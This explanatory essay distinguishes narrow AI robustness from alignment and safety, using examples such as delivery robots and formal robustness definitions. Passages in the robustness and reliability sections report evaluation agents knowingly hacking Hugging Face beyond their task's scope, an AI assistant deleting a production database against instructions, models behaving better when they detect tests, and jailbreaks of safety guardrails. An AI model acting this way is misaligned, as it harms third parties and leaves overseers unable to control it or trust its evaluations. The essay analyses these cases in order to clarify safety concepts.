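# AI robustness and AI safety: why a technically robust model can still pursue the wrong objective

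## Training, objectives and the question at issue

In machine learning, a system is robust if its performance stays stable when its inputs or surroundings change. A classifier that still recognises road signs in fog, for example, is robust to fog. Safety is broader, and means roughly that the risk of harm from a system is acceptably low where people use it. The two overlap, since a car that misreads signs in fog can hurt someone. But a system can also hurt someone by continuing to perform well at a task nobody wanted done. Whether a robust system is safe therefore depends partly on what it has learned to do, and so on how developers train it.

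### How training works

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers shape its behaviour indirectly, by choosing an objective function, which scores the model's performance, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the parameters to improve that score. In the usual arrangement, as *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes it, the objective function returns a larger value the more errors the model makes, and training lowers that value through many slight changes to the parameters. An objective function of this kind is called a loss. Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x when its parameters are θ. The aim of training is to find the θ that minimises the average error between f(x; θ) and the correct answer y over a collection of examples. For a model that finds traffic lights in photographs, x is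 a photograph, y is the correct label, and the loss reflects the model's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning replaces the correct answer with a reward, a number that comes back after the model acts. In this setting, researchers usually call the model an agent and its rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy. Training searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + …], where each r is the reward at one step. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) follows a standard textbook in saying that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. This is convenient shorthand, but the reward changes the policy only during training. Afterwards, the model's output depends on what the model learned. It no longer depends directly on the training objective, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*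 (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out.

Current language models are trained in several stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pre-training on an enormous body of data gives the model a broad base of information. For a language model, the task at this stage is typically to predict the next word. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples, reward outputs that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Each stage has its own objective, usually with a term that keeps the model close to where the previous stage left it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the outcome as a blend of partly conflicting objectives. A modern chatbot therefore has no single training objective.

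Training also covers only some of the situations a model will meet. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains why this matters. If two settings of the parameters, θ and θ′, both score well on the training data but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, the training score cannot determine which one the developers end up with. That depends on the built-in biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training.

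A shift can come from the environment, as when snow falls on streets that a robot has only encountered dry, or from the agent's own actions. In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. While the agent was still unskilled, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, trees became scarce, and continuing to chop quickly led to complete deforestation in most runs and a long stretch of almost no reward.

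### Three kinds of objective

A hypothetical courier firm wants its delivery robot to bring parcels to the right people promptly and undamaged, without knocking anyone over on the pavement. This is the intended objective, and it exists whether or not anyone has written it down. The firm's engineers find most of it hard to put into a formula, so they reward the robot for parcels per hour, counted by a scan at each doorstep. This is the specified objective. It is also a proxy, because it only approximates what the firm wants.

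In use, the robot drops boxes from a height onto the step, scans them and leaves for the next address. Someone who had never seen the reward formula would describe its goal as getting the most scans per hour, regardless of the parcels' condition. This is the robot's behavioural objective, the goal that best fits what the trained system does.

Here the behavioural objective matches the specified one, but both differ from what the firm intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call such behaviour specification gaming. A different mismatch can arise even if the engineers get the reward right, with proper penalties for breakages and near misses. Suppose the customer's porch light was on in every training street. The robot might learn to deliver to lit porches. It would then make every delivery correctly until it reached a street where the neighbour's light was on instead, and there it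 would deliver to the neighbour. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

Rudner and Toner draw almost the same distinctions in different terms. Their example is a robot that has to carry a mug across a room within a certain time and without breaking anything. The "ideal specification" is everything the designer wants the robot to do. The "design specification" is the formula the designer implements, which might include a bonus for keeping clear of other objects and a penalty for slowness. The "revealed specification" is the behaviour people then observe. They think the three typically differ because complex goals are hard to express in simple equations, some goals take a long series of decisions to reach, and designers fail to foresee every situation. Careful engineering narrows the gap but doesn't guarantee that it closes.

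### What it means for a model to optimise something

People readily say that the robot "optimises" parcels per hour. The sentence can carry two quite different claims.

Saying that a model pursues an objective can be a claim about its inner structure, meaning that the network itself carries out a search. The model runs through possible outputs or plans, scores them against an objective that it explicitly represents, and selects those that score high. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that work like this. A bottle cap does not qualify, because although a human designer searched through possible shapes to find one that keeps water in, the cap itself does not search. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but according to Hubinger and colleagues, the classifiers do not in general perform any optimisation of their own.

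On a behavioural reading, the sentence means only that the model's behaviour fits the objective. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of techniques that infer, from observed behaviour, a reward that would explain it. They accept that everything has an objective under this definition, since even a bottle cap scores perfectly on the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues avoid this triviality by attributing a goal only when there is some non-trivial task that the model performs nearly optimally in the setting in question, without further tuning. They do not require the model to represent the goal internally or to have any "desire" to pursue it.

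The behavioural reading is better for a question about safety. A broken parcel harms the customer just as much whether or not the robot contains a search process, and observers can study behaviour without first working out what happens inside the model. From here on, saying that a model "pursues" a goal means that the goal describes its behaviour well.

A drawback of this choice is that several goals can fit the same behaviour, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that seeks the right address and a robot that seeks a lit porch behave identically on every street where the only lit porch is at the right address. A true claim about inner structure would help with prediction here. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model with an internal search should tend to keep optimising its internal objective under distribution shift, because its behaviour is computed from that objective. A behavioural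 description offers no comparable assurance, because it summarises behaviour in observed situations and may need revising in new ones.

### Alignment with intentions and with values

Alignment is agreement between what a system pursues and a target that people set for it. Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, several kinds of preference, interests and values as possible targets. The difference between intentions and values is the most relevant to safety.

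In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as the AI trying to do what you want it to do. On the behavioural reading, this means that the system's behavioural objective matches what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) intends, although "trying" sounds like a claim about inner structure. Value alignment instead requires the system to pursue something ethically acceptable. What counts as ethically acceptable remains an open question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the true ones.

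A system can have intent alignment without value alignment. Suppose the owner of the courier firm sells counterfeit medicines. He wants the parcels to arrive intact, on time and by routes that avoid the police, and the robot does exactly this, yet the buyers may die from the medicines. *Position* (2024) lists this as a known weakness of using intentions as the target, since a principal may well intend something harmful or unethical. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) raises the same concern about instructions and preferences. The problem can also arise without malicious intent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of systems that satisfy users' preferences in the pursuit of "engagement" and help misinformation spread.

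A current chatbot might well refuse to help the counterfeiter. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) traces such refusals to alignment training, in which developers apply their own criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Because the refusal follows the developer's intentions rather than the user's, calling a model "intent-aligned" is incomplete without saying whose intentions it follows.

Researchers also have to decide when to fix the target against which alignment is judged. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that some researchers judge alignment by consequences, so a harmful outcome can itself count as misalignment. He objects that almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards, which would make alignment a label for failure rather than a testable property. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind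 today's language models, in 2000. The system might reasonably have counted as aligned by the knowledge of the time, and a disaster involving transformers decades later should not change that verdict.

This seems right, because the word "safety" already covers consequences, and it helps to have another word for the match between a system and its target. A system can then be aligned and still do harm by accident, or be misaligned and happen to do none. Rudner and Toner, writing from the engineering side, similarly hold that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm because its designer is malicious or indifferent, or because it fails in some way unrelated to specification.

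### The question

Suppose testers choose a measure of the delivery robot's performance and a range of perturbations, meaning changes to its inputs or conditions. They send it out in rain and over potholes, shine lights into its camera, and put stickers over the house numbers. Its performance doesn't drop in any of these tests. If a model's performance holds up under every perturbation tested, what can we conclude about its safety?

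The value of a stable test result depends on what the testers measured. If they counted parcels per hour, a robot that drops boxes from a height passes as easily as a careful one, and may well score higher. If they counted intact deliveries and near misses with pedestrians, the same stability would be much stronger evidence of safety. Neither result shows what the robot does in untested conditions, whether its owner's purposes are acceptable, or whether anyone could stop it during a delivery. Stability is still worth having, because a robot that cannot navigate in the rain is dangerous whatever its objective.

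Some definitions of robustness include safety. Bengio and colleagues define it as "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances", so a robust system is by definition safe, at least within that range. The original difficulty remains, because steady scores cannot establish that a system is robust in this sense until someone shows that the scores measure safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also includes "safe limits" in its account of robustness, but it treats specification (whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions) and assurance (whether human operators can analyse and understand the system) as separate categories of safety problem. Defining robustness narrowly, as the stability of a stated measure, keeps these issues distinct.

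The distinction affects real decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for such a release depends on robustness, because the safeguards have to keep working when users try to defeat them. Evidence that they withstand attack is good evidence about misuse, but it still needs careful interpretation. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that part of a good score may reflect the test itself.

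Things can also go wrong without misuse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and called it a "misalignment incident". According to Großmann's summary, agents recognised that the attack was unintended and continued anyway. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Testing whether a model resists malicious users would not, by itself, show whether it will knowingly go beyond the intended scope of a task.

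## What robustness means

When a courier firm calls its delivery robot "robust", no one can check the claim until the firm states what should stay stable, under which changes, and how much loss it will tolerate. The robot might stay on schedule in any weather but break more parcels on wet days. It might keep up its delivery rate in heavy rain but not in snow. Or it might make two fewer deliveries an hour in a storm, which only some customers would accept.

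### The parts of a robustness claim

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives a general definition of robustness with four parts. The robustness target is the thing that should stay stable, and the robustness modifier is the thing that changes. The modifier's domain is the range of changes that count, and the target's tolerance is the largest change in the target that people will accept. A complete robustness claim therefore specifies a target, a tolerance and the set of perturbations defined by the modifier and its domain.

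In symbols, let T be the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, and let d measure the distance between two values of the target. Then T is robust to M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The expression do(M = m) comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m. For the robot, T could be deliveries per hour, M the rainfall, D the range from 0 to 20 millimetres of rain an hour, and α two deliveries an hour. Suppose the robot makes 12 deliveries an hour in dry weather and only a drop in deliveries counts. The claim is then true if the robot would make at least 10 deliveries an hour at every rate of rainfall in D.

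The word "every" makes this standard strict, because a single bad value in the domain makes the claim false, however rarely it occurs. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability and can therefore give a favorable estimate when the disastrous scenario is unlikely. The claim also concerns what would happen under changes that nobody has made. Testers usually try only some of the values in D, so good results support the claim but do not prove it.

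Robustness is sometimes undesirable. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's prediction. Researchers found these maps to be robust to the specifics of the model, but a map that looks much the same whichever model made the prediction can hardly explain that prediction.

Which property of a system needs to be robust depends on what people use the system for. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and compares a video filter for children with a shoplifter detector. The filter needs high precision, meaning nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks many acceptable videos. The detector may need high recall, meaning it catches most shoplifters, even if it raises false alarms. A change in lighting that lowered precision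 but not recall would defeat the filter's purpose but might matter little to the shop.

The relevant perturbations and tolerances also depend on the application. Freiesleben and Grote observe that hostile manipulation of inputs matters a great deal for a self-driving car but may not matter at all to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. They would also set a much tighter tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

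The definitions in international standards are less careful about this. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a joint document of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". According to a note, these include hardware failure as well as unusual input. No system meets this definition if it is read literally. Freiesleben and Grote point to the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which imply that every model's performance drops under some conditions.

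The testing procedure in the same document is more sensible because it includes the parts missing from the definition. Its first step is to state the robustness goals, identify the targets and choose the metrics, before anyone plans a test. These choices also matter legally, because Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. Tamponi and colleagues object that the Act contains no metrics or thresholds, so providers have to decide for themselves what they must demonstrate.

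Some definitions require only that the output stay the same, regardless of performance. A draft third part of the ISO/IEC series defines "stability" as invariant output under specified perturbations of the input. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, the AI literature mainly uses "robustness" in this way, as a property of the model at a given input. A camera system that reads every house number as 8 would meet such a definition because its output never changes. Freiesleben and Grote exclude such systems by treating good performance in ordinary conditions as a precondition for robustness, and they remark that a model without it has more serious problems.

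### Adversarial robustness

In adversarial robustness, an opponent chooses the perturbation. As before, f(x; θ) is the model's output on input x, and y is the correct answer. Write L for the loss. The opponent may add a change δ to the input, as long as its size ‖δ‖ stays within a budget ε. The model's adversarial loss on this example is

max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y).

The worst-case loss on an example is the highest loss that any permitted change to the example can produce. Averaging it over many examples gives a score for the whole model, and developers can train the model to make that score small. The set of permitted changes is called the domain, and the tolerance is the largest worst-case loss that someone decides to accept.

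Suppose the delivery robot takes two measurements, x₁ and x₂, from each house number and computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂. The robot reads the number as 6 if the score is positive and as 8 otherwise. The loss is 0 for a correct reading and 1 for a mistake. At a house numbered 6, the measurements are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, so the score is 0.7 and the reading is correct.

If a prankster with a marker pen can shift each measurement by up to 0.1, the worst he can do is lower x₁ to 0.4 and raise x₂ to 0.5. The score falls to 0.2, which is still positive, so the adversarial loss is 0. With a budget of 0.2, he can reach x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.6. The score is then −0.3, the robot reads 8, and the adversarial loss is 1. The model is therefore robust on this house at a budget of 0.1 but not at 0.2.

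Random damage of the same size is much less dangerous. If each measurement shifted by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, with all amounts equally likely, the robot would misread the number only about 5% of the time. A tester who used random smudges could easily conclude that a system is robust even though an opponent can defeat it at will.

An attacker can do far more with a photograph than with two measurements, because changes to thousands of pixels can add up even when each is too small for a person to notice. Freiesleben and Grote describe attacks in which imperceptible noise makes a medical model classify moles as malignant with high confidence. On one common explanation, models learn every pattern that helps them predict, and attackers exploit the ones that people cannot make sense of. Existing defences tend to work only against certain attacks, and some may reduce accuracy on ordinary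 inputs.

Because text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, researchers have asked how many words they can substitute before a text classifier changes its answer. For a chatbot, perturbations include anything a user might type, and attacks often target its refusal of harmful requests. Users who get round these refusals with a cleverly worded prompt have "jailbroken" the model.

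As of mid-2026, frontier models are not robust in this sense. In 2025, Zou and colleagues reported that participants in a large competition had found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of deployed AI systems. In 2026, Davies and colleagues found that the best attack algorithms still succeed against state-of-the-art models. The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless found in 2025 that developers' efforts had greatly increased the work needed to break a safeguard. A realistic claim that a current chatbot is robust therefore has to limit the attacker's hours of skilled effort, rather than the changes they can make to an image's pixels. Even within that limit, the claim usually covers only the attacks people have tried.

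### Distributional robustness

Distributional robustness concerns the whole mixture of situations that a model meets. Training and testing usually assume one probability distribution over examples, call it P. The developers now specify a family of distributions, 𝒰, that the model might face in use. The model's distributionally robust loss is

max over all Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[L(f(x; θ), y)],

where E_Q is the average over examples drawn from Q. In words, this is the highest average loss that any distribution in the family can produce. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long mathematical survey, uses the name "ambiguity set" for such a family. (Strictly, the maximum may be a limit that no single distribution reaches.)

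*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers in detail a family of distributions called a "ball", which contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the observed data.

An example with two delivery robots shows how the calculation works. Their loss is the number of failed deliveries per hundred, which depends on the weather. Normally, 90% of deliveries take place in dry weather and 10% in rain. The firm wants to be ready for any mixture with up to 30% rain and up to 10% snow.

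| | Dry | Rain | Snow | Usual weather | Worst permitted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 6 | 20 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Robot B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

For robot A, the worst mixture has as much rain and snow as the family allows, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.0 failures per hundred. The same mixture gives 4.4 for robot B. Robot A therefore fails less often than robot B in the usual weather but more often in the worst case. If the firm tolerates a rise of one failure per hundred, only robot B is robust.

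The formula measures the level of the worst-case loss, whereas Freiesleben and Grote's definition measures the change from a baseline, so they can give different results. A third robot that failed half its deliveries in every kind of weather would show no change but have a high worst-case loss of 50.

The choice of family can affect which robot the firm accepts. If the firm leaves out snow, it will not discover robot A's weakness. If it includes a city where snow falls every day, it may reject a robot that would have served its customers well. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that graded eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift, as when loan applicants learn which small transactions raise their credit score. Developers can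 hardly list all the ways people will respond to a system before it exists.

Adversarial robustness fits the same scheme. If 𝒰 contains every distribution that results from moving each example by at most ε, the worst average loss over 𝒰 equals the average of the highest losses each example can reach within ε. Adversarial attacks, such as altering an object with a marker pen, are then distribution shifts chosen with unusually good information about the model.

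### The loss comes from outside

Both formulas contain L, which someone has to choose before calculating anything. Suppose the firm counts missed doorstep scans instead of failed deliveries. A robot that drops boxes from a height and scans them might miss one scan per hundred in any weather. Its worst-case loss is then 1, far lower than robot A's or robot B's. If the firm counts broken parcels, the same robot might have a worst-case loss of 30. Both calculations are correct, but taking a maximum over perturbations cannot show which quantity the firm should have counted.

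Freiesleben and Grote place the choice of loss in the first stage of development, which they call task conceptualisation, before data collection. Their framework lets researchers treat that choice as a modifier and ask how much a model's performance in use depends on it, but they do not pursue the question because there is almost no research on it. Such a study would need some measure of performance in use as its target, and researchers could still question whether that measure was the right one.

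The formulas can capture people's intentions through the correct answer y, and in image classification they largely do. If people have labelled the house numbers correctly and the loss reflects how bad each mistake is, a low worst-case loss is good evidence that the model does what they want within the tested range. But that evidence depends on the labels. Many systems that act in the world learn from a reward instead, and nobody has a list of correct actions to check them against.

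### The broad sense

Many people use "robust" to mean something more. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes robust systems as ones that "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances". These circumstances include unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail.

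The same passage gives a working definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By these two definitions, robustness is alignment that lasts, so calling a system "robust but misaligned" is a contradiction.

In the narrow sense of robustness, a machine can be both robust and misaligned. The box-dropping robot maintains its scan rate in rain and snow, so its scan rate is robust to the weather. It also breaks parcels that the firm wanted intact, so it is misaligned with the firm's intentions. These descriptions are compatible because robustness here is about the stability of a measure, while misalignment is about how behaviour relates to intention. How often training produces such machines is a separate, empirical question.

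Even in the broad sense of robustness, calling a system "robust" and "misaligned" is a contradiction only when both words refer to the same people's intentions and the same range of conditions. The counterfeiter's robot, which delivers fake medicines exactly as its owner wishes, continues to behave as intended but is misaligned with any acceptable values. A system may also behave as intended across a broad range of conditions and pursue something else outside that range.

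The *Singapore Consensus* presents its definitions as a record of its own usage and doesn't claim that they are better than others. It treats the correctness of the goal as a separate task called validation, which means checking whether the developers built the right system. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification. So the broad definition of robustness doesn't remove the question of whether the objective is right, which falls under validation.

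### Does robustness already include alignment?

Someone could object that the narrow sense is artificial, because nobody wants stability for its own sake. Even the standards offer decent support for this view. Tamponi and colleagues cite an ISO/IEC standard on AI quality that defines performance as how well a system performs its intended tasks. If so, "maintaining performance" already refers to intentions, and the box-dropping robot has no good performance to maintain. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes another standard that refers to performance "as intended by the developers", though this phrase is ambiguous, since the developers might intend a level of performance or a kind of behaviour. The RICE list of alignment goals, whose first letter stands for robustness, also counts correctness of the objective as part of robustness.

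Robustness can legitimately be defined to include success at the intended task, but then, as with definitions that include safety, a steady score is not enough to show that a model is robust. The usual metrics, such as accuracy and recall, cannot establish that they measure success at that task. The broader definition therefore changes which models people may call "robust" without adding evidence about what those models do. A parcel firm with a steady scan rate would learn nothing more about its broken parcels by adopting it.

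Researchers also disagree on whose intentions robustness would include. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) call a state robust for a system if, roughly, perturbations don't move the world out of the set of states that the system desires. They define alignment separately, by how much several systems benefit from working together. Under their definition of robustness, a system that reliably kept the world as it preferred would be robust whether or not anyone else wanted the result.

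European policy draws another boundary, between robustness and ethics. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) cites a European Commission expert group that requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. This list would be redundant if robustness included ethical acceptability. It leaves open whether robustness includes following the developers' intentions, because those can be unethical. Some researchers instead split the broad notion of robustness in two, and ask separately whether a system stays competent and whether it keeps the same goal when conditions change.

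### How arguments slide between the two senses

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 10,000 attack prompts, finds that its refusal rate on harmful requests falls only from 99% to 98%, and announces that the chatbot is robust. A customer who has read that robust systems continue to behave as intended concludes that the chatbot will behave as intended in their business.

The announcement is true in the narrow sense of "robust", where the target is the refusal rate, the perturbations are the 10,000 prompts, and the tolerance is about one percentage point. The customer's general principle is true by definition in the broad sense. But the conclusion follows only if "robust" has the same meaning in both, and the test did not show that the chatbot is robust in the broad sense. The chatbot might flatter its users, or knowingly exceed the scope of a task as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face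 incident, without changing its refusal rate.

Research on robustness can contribute to alignment, even though a system that is robust in the narrow sense can still be misaligned. For example, a developer may intend a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a jailbreak can make it comply. Making the refusals hold under attack preserves a piece of aligned behaviour. It does not improve behaviour outside the target, and if the target is a bad proxy, it may preserve the wrong behaviour.

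Both mistakes are harder to make if the developer states the full claim: "Under these 10,000 prompts, the refusal rate on this set of harmful requests fell by one percentage point." The customer can then see that the test did not measure flattery, and the sceptic can see which intended behaviour the work protected.

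## What safety means and how it differs from reliability

A customer who learns that a chatbot's refusal rate fell by one percentage point under attack knows how steady its refusals are. To judge whether it is safe, the customer would also want to know what harm it could do in their business, how likely that harm is, and how much of it is acceptable.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the word "safety" covers. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that participants in the workshop, held for the US National Science Foundation, had no single concise definition. Some defined safety by the states a system may enter, as when a car never exceeds the speed limit. Others started from resistance to adversaries, or from the people who deal with the system. The last group wanted systems to provide explanations, and in presenting their view the report concludes that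 a model is unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. That goes too far, since bad reasoning is a sign that a model may fail later and isn't a harm in itself.

### Definitions of safety and a case of misuse

A case of deliberate misuse shows where the main definitions differ. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to an image generator and asks for a fake nude of her. The generator has no filter against such requests and produces the picture, which he passes round the office. Nobody has hacked the generator, and it has done what its user asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "nudification" among the kinds of misuse that have grown most sharply.

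Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define a system as safe if it avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, environments or institutions, even when its goals, inputs or conditions of use are uncertain. They define security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system. The distinction is useful because accidents and attacks call for different tools. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. To catch accidental errors, she can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate changes.

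The image generator case doesn't fit neatly under either safety or security. The man intended the harm, so it isn't clearly "unintended". Lin and colleagues place misuse under security when someone deliberately exploits a weakness, for example by getting past a chatbot's filters. But the generator had no filter to get past, and the request left its data, algorithms and operations intact. If the case counts as a safety failure because the developer did not intend the harm, then so does every harmful jailbreak, and intent no longer separates safety from security. That reasoning also fails if the developer built the generator to undress people in photographs, because the developer and the user then both intended the picture.

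Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on detecting fake nudes therefore qualifies, whatever anyone intended. They defend this "Safety Conception" against researchers who limit the field to catastrophes from future systems and against those who treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They also deny that it covers everything, since questions about power and legitimacy, for instance, are not naturally questions about reducing harm.

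However, their definition describes a field of research. We cannot use it to judge whether the image generator is safe, because a team can aim to reduce harm without succeeding.

In system safety engineering, which developed around nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and missiles, safety means preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). Analysts list the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and estimate the risk of each by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. They then decide how much risk is tolerable and add safety functions to reduce the risk to that level. Besides injuries, NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) includes destroyed property, lost missions and environmental damage among the harms.

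For the image generator, the hazard is that it produces sexual images of real people without their consent. The harm is severe, and its likelihood depends on how many users ask for such images and how often the generator produces them. A user's bad intentions raise the likelihood, but the harm still belongs in the assessment. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. The generator harmed someone outside it, so the case is about safety.

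This definition handles misuse best, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that engineers can inform this decision but cannot settle it, because it raises moral and political questions. Likelihoods are also hard to estimate. Khlaaf concedes that developers cannot yet quantify the failures of AI systems as engineers do for mechanical parts. Even so, defining safety in terms of acceptable risk at least focuses attention on the right questions, namely what harm a system could do where people actually use it and how probable that harm is.

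### Why reliable systems have accidents

People often treat safety as a matter of making things fail less. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering and argues that it is false. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety, for her, is the absence of accidents, where an accident involves an "unplanned and unacceptable loss". (The word "unplanned" would let the image generator off, since the man planned the harm, but her argument about reliability does not depend on it.)

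Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched on 3 January 1999. According to Easterbrook (2001), its mission was to land near the planet's south pole and dig for water ice. During the descent the lander unfolded its legs, and the movement produced spurious signals in the electronics, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been led to believe that such signals meant touchdown, so their software shut down the descent engines while the lander was still in the air, causing it to crash.

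On this explanation of the loss, the legs behaved normally for their design and the software followed its requirements, but the designers had failed to account for how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Perfectly reliable legs and software would have produced the same crash.

A whole system can do its job reliably and still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that manufactures its products very reliably while releasing toxic materials into the surroundings. This example is clearer than the lander, which could be called unreliable as a whole because it never carried out its mission. The lander would then show only that reliable parts can make an unreliable system.

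The sceptic can still add "release no toxins" to the plant's specification, which would make the plant unreliable. Leveson would call that addition a constraint, meaning a limit on the acceptable ways of pursuing the mission. Engineers should write such constraints down, but they have to discover them first, and counting how often the plant violates its existing specification will not show engineers what is missing from it. Constraints can also conflict. The doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, yet they must open anywhere in an emergency. Somebody has to decide which constraint gives way, and when, before asking whether the doors are reliable.

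Unreliable behavior can also keep a system safe. Operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable by definition, but Leveson notes that they have often prevented accidents by doing so, while an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened because operators followed their instructions. Engineers sometimes have to trade reliability against safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher.

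Much AI safety research is nevertheless about reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. They compare work on robustness and accuracy in classifiers to reliability engineering. The proportions call for some caution because their database search looked for variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", so it could include a robustness paper that never used the word "safety". The search also ended in November 2023.

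Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, arrange the terms differently. They treat reliability as the broad notion and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means that failures do limited damage. Their safety score is

R = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation].

Here P(violation) is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and E[severity | violation] is the average severity of those violations on a scale up to 1.

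Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as part of reliability but leave it out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide rare but severe failures. If an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and never breaks a constraint, its safety score is 1 and the average of all four is 0.85. If it does the worst kind of damage in one task out of a hundred, its safety score is 0.99 and the average is 0.8475. A company that looked only at the average would hardly notice the difference, even if the second agent wiped out a database every hundred tasks. They cite a real case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

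### When a system does what people intend

Khlaaf argues that meeting people's real intentions, like meeting a specification, is not enough to make a system safe. She complains that the AI community has let developers "abdicate safety" by treating a system that meets its intent as a safe one. In engineering, a system requirement describes functions that will satisfy what stakeholders want, and she argues that value alignment is such a requirement. Safety analysis covers the harm that could follow even if the system meets all its requirements, including harm that comes from the intent itself.

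Her example is a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane before a turn. The car could satisfy this by cutting in front of a lorry, so the matching safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A safety analyst has to consider the lorry driver, even if the passenger who wanted to turn left never did.

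The counterfeiter's delivery robot serves a harmful intent, but Khlaaf's argument also applies when the intent is good. Even if developers specify a system to avoid harm, she expects unexplored dangers to remain, because such systems are complex and people use them on a large scale.

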